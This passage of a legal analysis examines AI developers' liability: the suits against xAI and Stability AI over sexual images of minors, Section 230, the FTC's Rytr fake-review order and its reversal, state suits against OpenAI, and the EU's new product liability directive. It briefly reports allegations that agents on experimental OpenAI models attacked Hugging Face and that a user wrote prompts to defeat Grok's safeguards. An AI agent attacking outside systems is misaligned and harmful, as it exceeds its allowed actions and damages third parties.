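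This control also creates evidence against the developer. The plaintiffs argue that xAI possessed and distributed the material because its servers held and sent it. The two new plaintiffs also allege reporting failures. According to Lieff Cabraser, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, found that police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports because the reports lacked information about the user. Michigan Public reports that the centre has also said many companies leave out useful details because the law does not require them. Leaving out details that the law does not require is weaker evidence of negligence than breaking the reporting rules, though a jury could still think it careless.

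Stability AI had no such control over downloaded copies, so the plaintiffs must show fault in how it trained the model or in its decision to publish it. Version 2 helps them because it was more restrictive, which makes it harder for Stability AI to argue that it could not have built such a model. Version 2 also gives some support to their claim that the company understood the risk, whatever the reason for its later choices.

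But the plaintiffs have to connect that choice to this app. If the app used a version released before version 2, the later removal of restrictions did not cause the teenagers' harm, and the plaintiffs would have to rely on the allegations about the original training data. If the app's maker retrained the model on sexual material, Stability AI could argue that a cleaner release would have made no difference. The research on training data cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would help the plaintiffs answer that argument, since it suggests that a developer's filtering can make later misuse harder, though not impossible.

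On the facts alleged, an API developer is easier to hold liable because it takes part in each harmful exchange and can interrupt it. An open-weight developer is further from the harm, but it knows when it releases the model that it is giving up the power to intervene, so a court could require more care before release. Negligence law could support either view.

### Unfair competition and public nuisance

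California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A breach of almost any statute can support a claim under the "unlawful" branch. The plaintiffs rely on federal offences of producing, distributing and possessing child sexual abuse material, and on federal trafficking law. Those offences require knowledge, which will be harder to prove against Stability AI because its servers may never have handled the images. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies' practices are "unfair" because the harm they cause far outweighs any benefit.

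The statute may do little for these plaintiffs, despite its apparent breadth. Since 2004 a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice, and the March complaint describes distress, lost privacy and fear of future harm. The plaintiffs also want xAI to hand over its revenues from the alleged wrongdoing. But in Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin (2003), the California Supreme Court limited private claimants to restitution, meaning money or property in which they had an interest, and the teenagers never paid xAI anything. The law is better suited to public prosecutors, who can seek civil penalties without showing a personal loss.

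A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as public health or safety. A private person can sue over one only if their injury differs from the public's. The plaintiffs say that the spread of this material harms society at large, and that the people it depicts suffer a particular injury. The claim of particular injury is easy to accept. It is less certain that selling an AI model can create a nuisance at all, because courts disagree about how far nuisance law applies to products.

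Courts have split on nuisance claims over lead paint. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld liability against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing of the danger. Rhode Island's Supreme Court had rejected a similar case in 2008, partly because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it caused harm. The Rhode Island approach would protect an open-weight developer almost completely. Under California's rule, a court considers whether the defendant created or helped to create the nuisance, so control at the time of the harm matters less. The plaintiffs would still need evidence of something more than an ordinary sale, and they have more of it against xAI, which advertised its "spicy" mode, than against Stability AI.

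### Section 230 and who created the image

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. It bars treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A social network therefore has strong protection when a user uploads a defamatory post, but none for an article its own staff wrote. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identified the teenagers' suit as a possible test of that boundary.

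The plaintiffs anticipate this defence in the first pages of their complaint. They describe each image as "the model's own creation", because the user writes a prompt but does not control how the model turns it into a picture. A developer would answer that the user supplied the photograph and the idea, and that the model only carried out the instruction, much like photo-editing software.

The leading case in this court's region is Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008). The appeals court held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but not if it merely offers a neutral tool that users misuse. Roommates.com required users to answer questions about sex and sexual orientation, which helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory listings. An image model contributes much more. When a user uploads a lawful photograph and the model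 returns an unlawful one, the model supplied the unlawful part, even though the user asked for it. That reading fits the words "in whole or in part" better than the comparison with photo-editing software.

Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI which generates new content would fall outside the protection. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the statute's main drafters, have said that they did not mean it to cover such output. Gorsuch's remark was not a ruling, and what legislators say decades after passing a law does not bind a court.

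The argument is weaker against Stability AI. If the app's maker ran the model, the image came from a computer that Stability AI neither owned nor operated, so it would be a stretch to call the image Stability AI's own content. The company also has less need of Section 230, and perhaps less claim to it, because the law protects online services and a downloaded model can run without one. The plaintiffs would do better to say that they are suing over a defective design rather than over published content.

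That distinction has worked before, but not reliably. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed, which they said had encouraged a fatal crash, because the claim concerned Snap's own design. In Doe v. Grindr (2025), the same court rejected design claims by a man who had used the dating app as a child, because meeting the alleged duties would have required Grindr to monitor what its users communicated. Developers can argue that a duty to prevent illegal images is also a duty to monitor users, and the plaintiffs can answer that they want the company to control what its model makes.

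A successful Section 230 defence would not necessarily end the case, because Congress has exempted some civil sex-trafficking claims from that section. The free-speech defence that Judge Conway considered should also matter less here. The plaintiffs cite several federal appeals decisions that deny First Amendment protection to sexual images altered to show an identifiable child.

### The state of the litigation

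No motion to dismiss or ruling on the merits was known as of early December 2026, so the claims remain allegations. The court does not appear to have ruled on the proposed classes or the Section 230 question. xAI did not respond to questions from NPR or CyberScoop.

A separate class action in the same court concerns images that Grok made and, for most of the plaintiffs, posted publicly on Musk's social network X. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists claims including defective design, negligence, public nuisance and unfair competition, so a ruling in it could influence whether Grok is treated as a product in the teenagers' case. The ruling would have much less bearing on a developer's responsibility for an integrator's app, because this second case involves no outside app.

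In that case xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause the proceedings while related criminal cases went ahead, and to move them to Texas. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that X's terms require its users to sue there. xAI said three plaintiffs had accepted those terms by continuing to use their accounts, which their lawyers disputed. The fourth plaintiff is not alleged to be an X user. On 28 September 2026 the judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He did not decide whether xAI was liable. Berger Montague, the law firm representing the plaintiffs, lists an October report that four firms will lead the Grok deepfake litigation, but does not say whether that includes the teenagers' suit.

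xAI has meanwhile sued a user. In July 2026 it filed a complaint in a Texas federal court against a South Carolina man who faces criminal charges over the sexual exploitation of minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that the company accuses him of breaching its terms of service and of writing prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. It wants damages and a permanent ban. The suit supports xAI's broader position that the user is the wrongdoer, but a win would not clear the company, because American law can hold a criminal and a careless supplier responsible for the same injury. His alleged success in getting round the safeguards could even help other claimants argue that they were too weak.

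xAI faces other lawsuits over Grok. A proposed class action from August 2026 alleges that xAI reuses Grok's abusive output as training material, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI hauled into court over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that in November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over sexual images of real people that users had made with Grok. The defendants include xAI under its newer name, SpaceX Super Intelligence.

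## The FTC's Rytr order: consumer law and tools that help others deceive

Public regulators, unlike the Tennessee teenagers suing xAI, can enforce consumer law without having lost money themselves. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused a small AI company called Rytr of giving its customers the means to produce fake reviews. It did not allege that Rytr itself had lied to the public. Rytr settled, and the FTC finalized an order against it that December. A year later, after a change of leadership, the FTC cancelled the order and concluded that Rytr had not broken the law.

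Rytr was an integrator that sold a writing service built on another company's model. But the dispute was about when a supplier is responsible for its customers' deception, and a developer that sells API access is also a supplier.

### What Section 5 forbids

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Only the FTC can enforce it, but many state consumer statutes let private people sue, as Garcia did in Florida.

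A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that it actually misled anyone. A practice is unfair, with or without a false statement, if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

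The rule on deception clearly covers a developer that exaggerates what its own chatbot can do. If a developer sells API access and says nothing misleading, the FTC would have to argue either that the developer's conduct was unfair or that it supplied the means for someone else's deception.

### How the doctrine reached suppliers

The second argument relies on the doctrine of means and instrumentalities. Ferguson (2024), then one of the FTC's two Republican commissioners, voted against the Rytr case and traced the doctrine's history in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. It grew out of FTC v. Winsted Hosiery, a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought from it knew the labels were false. The Court held that the company was still a wrongdoer, because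 it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

Most of the later cases involved something that was deceptive or unlawful from the start. For decades the FTC pursued the makers of punchboards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries. It also acted against suppliers of mislabelled art and against the organisers of pyramid schemes, who gave recruits false claims to repeat. In Regina Corp. v. FTC (1963), a supplier had given retailers a misleading list price, which they passed on to shoppers.

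Products with both honest and dishonest uses are harder cases. The main precedent is Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC (1963), in which a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to another company, which used the name to pass off its own clocks as the clockmaker's. A federal appeals court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about the fraud and did nothing to stop it.

Lawyers disagree about how much a supplier must know. Ferguson wrote that the supplier must know, or have reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5. Later in the same statement he was stricter, saying the government must show that the defendant "knew that he was participating" in someone else's wrongdoing. The difference matters to developers because "reason to know" could cover a developer that had warning signs in its records but never read them. Waltham Watch doesn't settle the point, since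 the clockmaker actually knew. The FTC's 1999 statement in a case against Shell Oil used a looser test, but it concerned suppliers who pass on their own false claims.

It is also disputed whether the supplier must have said anything false. Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) that a defendant is directly liable only for its own misrepresentations. Ferguson acknowledged that the precedents are inconsistent and that some courts treat the doctrine as a form of aiding and abetting. If Holyoak is right, a company that supplies only a model would almost never be liable under the doctrine.

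### The case against Rytr

Rytr offered 43 writing tools for tasks such as drafting emails and plotting stories, and one of them wrote testimonials and reviews. A user chose a tone and typed a few words, and the tool wrote the text. The FTC's *Complaint* describes a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" and received a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. The FTC alleged that such reviews "would almost certainly be false" for anyone who copied and published them.

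A Rytr subscription costing $29 a month allowed unlimited output. According to the usage records, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, and another generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The FTC charged Rytr with supplying the means and instrumentalities of deception, and with the unfair practice of offering a tool that was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. It also alleged that the tool had little or no legitimate use. The final order, dated 16 December 2024, banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. The commissioners had approved the order by three votes to two. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2024) had urged them to do so because it thought the injury was foreseeable.

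### Why the FTC reversed itself

The two dissenters mainly objected that the FTC had not identified any published Rytr review, let alone one that had misled a shopper. Holyoak said the FTC treated drafts as finished reviews, when a user might edit them. She gave the example of a dog owner who reads the shampoo draft, realises that the pet is in fact shedding more, and writes a more useful review.

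Ferguson argued that under the FTC's theory, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would also be breaking the law, because somebody might use their products to write a false advertisement. He drew a comparison with copyright law, where the Supreme Court refused in Sony (1984) to hold the maker of Betamax video recorders liable for copying by its customers, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In Grokster (2005), the Court let copyright owners pursue companies that had distributed file-sharing software with the aim of encouraging infringement. Ferguson also thought banning a tool that helps people write raised a free-speech problem.

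By the end of 2025 Ferguson chaired the FTC, and he and Mark Meador were the only members of the five-seat commission. On 22 December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025), they voted 2–0 to set the order aside. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two reasons. The political reason is that President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation". The other is that the 2024 complaint had not described a breach of Section 5.

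On the law, the commissioners recognised at least three situations in which the doctrine may apply:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which the sellers use on consumers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5.

They found that Rytr fitted none of them. Rytr had not written marketing material, and its tool could produce an honest first draft. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that customers were using the reviews to deceive people. The unfairness charge failed because the complaint showed no likely injury and the FTC gave no evidence for its claim that the tool had no benefits.

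Their point about injury is persuasive, because the FTC had Rytr's records and could have looked for the reviews online. Their point about knowledge is weaker, because an honest reviewer does not need thousands of first drafts, let alone 83,000 about moving services. The FTC could have alleged that these accounts gave Rytr reason to know, and sought an order limited to high-volume users. The pencil comparison is also incomplete, because Rytr, unlike a pencil maker, invented the customer's experience with a dog shampoo and kept a record of it.

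The commissioners did not discuss FTC v. Neovi (2010), which is probably the best precedent against a company in Rytr's position. Neovi ran a website that created and delivered cheques for its users without properly checking that they controlled the bank accounts, and fraudsters used it heavily. A federal appeals court held that Neovi had itself engaged in an unfair practice, even though others committed the fraud. Neovi produced the cheques, much as Rytr's service produced the reviews, and the FTC did not need to show that Neovi had lied to anyone. But the FTC had extensive evidence of real losses in Neovi, which it lacked against Rytr.

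No court has ruled on the Rytr order or its cancellation, and Rytr agreed to both. Holyoak warned in 2024 that companies change their behaviour in response to settlements, even when a judge would probably have rejected the underlying legal theory. The cancellation is also limited as a statement of law. It shows how the present FTC is likely to use its powers, but a later commission could take a different view.

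### The company whose model Rytr used

Rytr appears to have run on OpenAI's GPT-3, at least in its early years. In Starter Story's *I Built A Simple AI Writing Tool That Makes $60K/Year*, Rytr's founder, Abhi Godara, says he had the idea while working with GPT-3 on another project. A review by Authority Hacker, a marketing website, says that Rytr was based on the GPT-3 API. The FTC charged only Rytr, and its complaint does not name a model supplier. Nothing suggests that the FTC pursued OpenAI over the reviews.

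Even the majority's theory in 2024 would have been difficult to use against OpenAI. It depended on a tool built specifically to write reviews, and on the allegation that the tool had almost no legitimate use, whereas GPT-3 had many legitimate uses. Rytr also shaped the output by reworking both what users typed and what the model returned, as Godara explains in Napier's *Interview with Abhi Godara*.

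The most promising argument against an API developer would be that it knew, or had reason to know, how a customer was using its model. If Rytr sent every request to OpenAI, OpenAI's servers handled the 83,000 reviews of moving services. OpenAI would probably have seen them as part of one large customer's traffic, without knowing which subscriber had asked for them. That makes "reason to know" hard to prove at first. But if a regulator or a victim had told the developer what the customer was doing, and the developer had kept supplying that customer, the case would look much more like Waltham Watch. A developer that reviews its customers' products before they launch would find it harder to claim that it didn't know what they did.

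This argument would almost never succeed against an open-weight developer, because the FTC would have to show what the developer knew, or should have known, about later users when it published the weights. Ferguson's pencil comparison fits such a developer much better than it fits Rytr.

However a developer releases its model, its own marketing could still make it liable for what integrators tell the public, and the 2025 order does not change this. Suppose a developer told its customers that its model never invents facts, and an integrator repeated the claim in advertisements. That would resemble Regina, where the supplier's misleading price reached shoppers through retailers.

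### The proposal to cover suppliers of impersonators

In October 2022 the FTC proposed a rule banning the impersonation of businesses or government bodies, which would also have covered anyone who provided the means and instrumentalities for it. Many commenters objected that this would make unwitting suppliers strictly liable. The FTC could have added a knowledge test, but it dropped that provision from the final rule, which it published on 1 March 2024.

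On the same day, the FTC published a second proposal, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). It would have extended the ban to the impersonation of individuals and made suppliers liable if they knew or had reason to know that customers would use their goods or services for unlawful impersonation. The FTC's announcement gave "an AI platform that creates images, video, or text" as an example. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, went further in a statement that the other two commissioners joined. She said the proposal would cover developers of AI software tools and other "upstream actors" who met the knowledge test, according to *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation-Fraud Rulemaking* (2024).

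A rule would have strengthened enforcement, because the FTC can generally seek civil penalties for a knowing breach of a rule but not for a first breach of Section 5. It would also have avoided a dispute over what the old cases require. Ferguson cited the proposal in his Rytr dissent as evidence that the FTC accepted a knowledge requirement, so the two sides were closer on the legal test than their votes suggest.

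The last known step was a notice of an informal hearing, which the FTC published on 26 December 2024, weeks before the change of administration. The FTC had issued no final rule on suppliers by early December 2026, and the current commission's position on Rytr makes one unlikely soon.

### The states

State attorneys general can bring similar cases without the FTC. Every state has a general consumer statute, and TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, notes that Section 5 does not displace state laws against unfair or deceptive practices unless the two are irreconcilable. The FTC's reversal on Rytr can still influence state cases. Florida's statute, for example, requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations of Section 5, so a developer sued there could cite the reversal.

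Several attorneys general have published advisories explaining how they think existing law applies to AI. In April 2024 the Massachusetts attorney general warned developers, suppliers and users that the state's consumer statute covers AI and that false claims about a system's quality or safety can breach it. The California attorney general went further in January 2025, taking the position that businesses may be liable for supplying AI products when they know, or should have known, that others will use them to break the law. That standard is close to the test in the stalled impersonation proposal. Advisories do not bind courts, but they show developers what an attorney general may argue.

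The best-known early settlement concerned a company's claims about its own product. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sold hospitals a tool that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals gave it patient data for this purpose. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that the model makes up. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement after concluding that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. Pieces agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure it advertises and to tell customers about the product's known risks. It denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, and no court ruled on the claim.

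Pieces made a specialised medical product, not a general-purpose model. But its customers were hospitals, so the case shows that an attorney general may use consumer law to police technical claims made to other organisations. A developer that publishes an error rate for integrators to rely on is open to the same kind of action, even if it never deals with the public. The attorney general would not need to prove what the developer knew about its customers.

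The states' larger cases have targeted OpenAI. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, in what the state's attorney general called the first state-led suit against OpenAI. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the ten counts include consumer protection, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The allegations concern OpenAI's own conduct, chiefly that it marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT's safety, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

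The eight coordinated state complaints of October 2026 take the same approach. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. The states say OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and continues to improve them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August. The allegations may all concern earlier events, which would matter more to an order changing the product than to penalties for past conduct.

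California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and the suit does not depend on a consumer having used ChatGPT. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Part of the case is about deception, since OpenAI had allegedly assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. The rest is about how OpenAI tested its models.

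The suits that Virginia and Oregon filed over Grok come closer to holding a developer responsible for others' conduct, because users asked for the sexual images, though they did so on xAI's own service. None of these state cases relies on a developer selling API access to an integrator that then deceived the public. San Francisco's earlier suit over nude images likewise targeted the websites' operators, not the makers of the models.

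Prosecutors have good reasons to choose their cases this way. ChatGPT and Grok carry their developers' names, and a state can quote what the companies told the public. In a supplier case, an attorney general would need evidence of what the developer knew about one customer among thousands, and would have to defend a doctrine that the FTC has just interpreted narrowly. California's advisory suggests that the state thinks such a case is possible, but it has not brought one against a general-purpose developer.

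## The EU's new product liability rules and the older British ones

Judge Conway had to decide whether a chatbot app was a product by comparing it with chairs, games and a ride-hailing app. The European Union settled that question for software in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and defines products to include software. The Directive is still a general law, covering smoke alarms and medical devices as well as chatbots, although its drafters had AI in mind. Britain still uses a 1987 Act that Parliament passed to implement the previous EU directive, and it is doubtful how far that Act covers software.

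### When the new rules start

The new rules cover products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text accidentally left out products placed on the market that day, which the old directive would no longer have covered either. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

A product is placed on the market when a business first supplies it in the EU, even for free. A model launched in November 2026 may therefore stay under the old rules for as long as its developer sells access to it. But under Recital 40, if an update or the system's own continued learning substantially modifies a product, the modified version counts as newly supplied on the date of the change. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but create no duties.) An integrator that launches a new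 app on an old model also places a new product on the market. Article 8 ties a component maker's liability to the finished product, so the new rules probably cover the old model's developer in that case too.

The directive requires each member state to pass its own law by 9 December 2026. Under settled EU law, an injured person cannot sue a private company under a directive that their country has failed to implement. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant would have to rely on the existing national statute, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

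National laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive, with a few exceptions. The main exception concerns the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. Member states that already refuse this defence can keep doing so if they notify the European Commission. Finland and Luxembourg left the defence out of their laws under the old directive.

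### Whether a bare model counts

The directive defines a product as any movable item, including software. Recital 13 adds that software qualifies whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as an online service. It also describes software developers as manufacturers, "including AI system providers" as the EU AI Act defines them.

The directive never mentions AI models. This omission could matter because the AI Act defines models and systems separately, as *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act* (Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell, 2025) explains. According to the AI Act's recitals, a model becomes a system only when someone adds parts such as a user interface. A developer that sells only a model could therefore argue that the directive's drafters named the providers of systems but left out model developers.

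Commentators differ over how clearly the directive covers AI models. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the law professor Philipp Hacker and the management professor Matthias Holweg write that it explicitly covers AI "systems and models". MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* likewise treats the developer of a model in a self-driving car as liable alongside the carmaker. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* is more cautious. It notes that the directive covers software supplied as an online service but not a genuine service, and that the line between them will stay uncertain until the EU's Court of Justice rules.

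Hacker and Holweg are probably right about the result, though "explicitly" is too strong. Recital 13 gives AI system providers as an example of software developers, and a model running on a developer's servers is software in the ordinary sense. An API developer could still argue that it provides a service, but that is hard to reconcile with a recital that covers cloud software.

Published weights raise a different problem, because recital 13 excludes information, the content of digital files and "the mere source code of software". A developer could compare weights to source code, since they are numbers in a file that do nothing until another program loads them. A claimant would reply that the weights largely determine what the running program does, and that the recital concerns software that causes damage when someone runs it. The claimant has the better argument, though no court has decided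 the point.

The exclusion of information also affects claims about what a chatbot tells people. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer will compare a chatbot's wrong medical answer to that column. But the newspaper only printed what a person wrote, whereas the software composes the chatbot's answer. A claimant would therefore complain about the software, much as Garcia complained about the design of Character.AI and not the ideas in its conversations.

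### The model as a component

Even if a model is not itself a product, it may be a component. The directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or connected to it. The term includes a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. API access fits this description well, because a chatbot app that sends every question to a developer's servers cannot answer without them.

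A developer that relied on being a service provider would have one argument left, based on the wording of Article 8. That article lists who is liable and mentions component manufacturers but not providers of related services, although the directive's definitions mention both. The argument is not absurd, since the integrator would be liable for the faulty service either way. However, the directive defines related services as components, and a court would probably treat whoever makes a component as its manufacturer.

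A component maker is liable if its component was defective, the component made the finished product defective, and its integration was within the control of the finished product's manufacturer. An integrator that builds its own app on an API controls the integration. It also has control when it authorises or consents to somebody else's connection, but under recital 18, merely leaving a connection technically possible is not consent. If a user connects an AI agent to a smart lock on their own initiative and the agent opens the door to a burglar, the agent's developer would be liable only if the agent was itself a product.

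Unlike the American doctrine in Garcia's case, the directive does not make the supplier of a sound component liable for helping to integrate it. But a developer could become liable for the whole product by presenting itself as the manufacturer, for example by putting its name or trademark on it. A small "powered by" label probably wouldn't be enough, but an app sold mainly under the developer's brand might be.

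If the developer and the integrator are both liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The companies can divide the cost between them by contract, but they cannot reduce the victim's rights. The directive also bars national caps on liability. Under the old directive, German law capped personal injury claims at €85 million for a series of identical defective products, which would have helped the developer of a model built into thousands of apps.

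### What makes a model defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, given the product's purpose, presentation and reasonably foreseeable uses. Foreseeable uses include some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. The court must also consider the product's ability to keep learning and the effect of other products used with it.

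Two recitals weaken defences that AI companies might use. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, so terms of use telling people not to seek medical advice from a model would not by themselves protect its developer. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so a developer would not escape liability merely because it could not have predicted a particular answer.

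These tests are easier to apply to a finished product than to a general-purpose model. The public can have fairly clear expectations of an app that checks drug doses, but it is harder to say how safe a model must be when the same model also writes poems and software. MLex quotes Andrew Tettenborn, a professor in Swansea, who asks what safety people should expect from a program that learns by itself and adds that a defect is hard enough to prove in a normal product. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that the mismatch is deeper, because AI products behave while the traditional test for defects looks for a fixed condition. Fault-based law can hold people and companies to standards of behaviour, but product liability law has no such standard for products.

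A court deciding how safe a model should be could look to the AI Act. The law firm Freshfields suggests that the Act's safety duties, including those for general-purpose models, can serve as a benchmark, depending on the duty. The duty to reduce systemic risks is much more relevant than the duty to document how a developer built the model.

Under Article 7(3), releasing a better product does not by itself prove that an earlier one was defective. This matters a good deal to developers because they replace their models every few months.

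### The harm the directive covers

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm. These are death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner did not use exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data that the owner did not use professionally. A claimant can recover for pain and distress so far as national law allows.

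Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves support a claim under the directive. The rejected job applicant in Brown's hiring example would therefore get nothing, and neither would a shopper misled by fake reviews. A family in Garcia's position would be claiming for a death, which the directive does cover. Victims of sexual deepfakes would need medical evidence of psychological harm. Hacker and Holweg point out that the directive does not cover much of the harm associated with generative AI, including discrimination and violations of personality rights.

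### Getting evidence and using presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets, and they can require technical material in a form an ordinary person can understand. According to Recital 42, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling evidence it already holds.

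These disclosure duties apply to defendants. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties, and disclosure before a case begins, to national law. Someone who sues only the integrator may therefore have no right under the directive to the developer's testing records, which is a good reason to sue the developer too. The duties also do not solve the Tennessee teenagers' problem of finding out which company's model an app used.

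A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it owes.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that protects against the risk in question.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. Under Article 10(4), claimants in complex cases need only show that a defect, or the causal link, was likely if proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not require the claimant to explain how the AI works.

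The claimant must still show a likelihood, and the defendant can rebut every presumption, so Hacker and Holweg overstate the change when they call it a "far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof". Avoiding a reversal is an express aim of recital 48.

The presumptions also seem to help claimants more against integrators than against developers. Article 10 refers to a defect in "the product" and to the link between that defect and the damage. It does not mention the further steps required against a component maker, where the claimant must also show that the component was defective and that it made the product defective. If the model is itself a product, the claimant can apply the presumptions to it directly, so whether it counts as a product affects proof as well as liability. A judge might read the article generously and reach the same result without settling that question.

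### The developer's defences

A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the finished product's defect resulted from that product's design or from instructions the manufacturer gave it. This is likely to be an API developer's main defence. The developer could argue that the integrator connected a general chatbot to patients' prescriptions without any checks, or told the model never to refuse a request. It may need the integrator's records to prove this. The defence is much weaker if the unaltered model gives the same dangerous answer without the integrator's instructions.

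A manufacturer can ordinarily defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Article 4 defines control to include the ability to supply updates, and a developer that runs its model on its own servers has that ability. A manufacturer can also argue that scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect, but this must be true for the whole period of control. A weakness that researchers discover a year after release can therefore count against a developer still offering the model.

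An open-weight developer loses control of its model in practice, but may still have control under this definition because it can publish a corrected version. Under Recital 51, a manufacturer is not liable when the owner fails to install an update the manufacturer supplied. The directive does not require updates, but a developer that publishes no correction for a known security flaw takes a legal risk. In this respect the directive is less favourable to open-weight developers than the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of negligence, under which companies that issue updates may be more likely to owe a duty of care.

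Under the EU rules, a third party's deliberate act does not reduce a developer's liability if a defect in the model contributed to the harm, whereas in California a developer may argue that a criminal user was a superseding cause. An EU court could still consider the user's behaviour when deciding whether the model was defective at all.

### Free and open-source models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute. A university that publishes a small model for research would probably be exempt. If a company then builds that model into a commercial product, the company, not the university, is liable for the model's defects.

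The exemption is much less certain for large companies. Publishing software on an open site counts as supplying it to the market only if the company does so in the course of a commercial activity. A company may release weights for free to attract customers to its paid products, and the directive covers free products supplied commercially. Some licences may also be too restrictive to qualify. Meta's ban on military use, for example, meant that users were not free to use its models for every purpose. MLex notes the exemption for model developers, but a developer relying on it would have to show that its release was non-commercial as well as free.

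### Modified models

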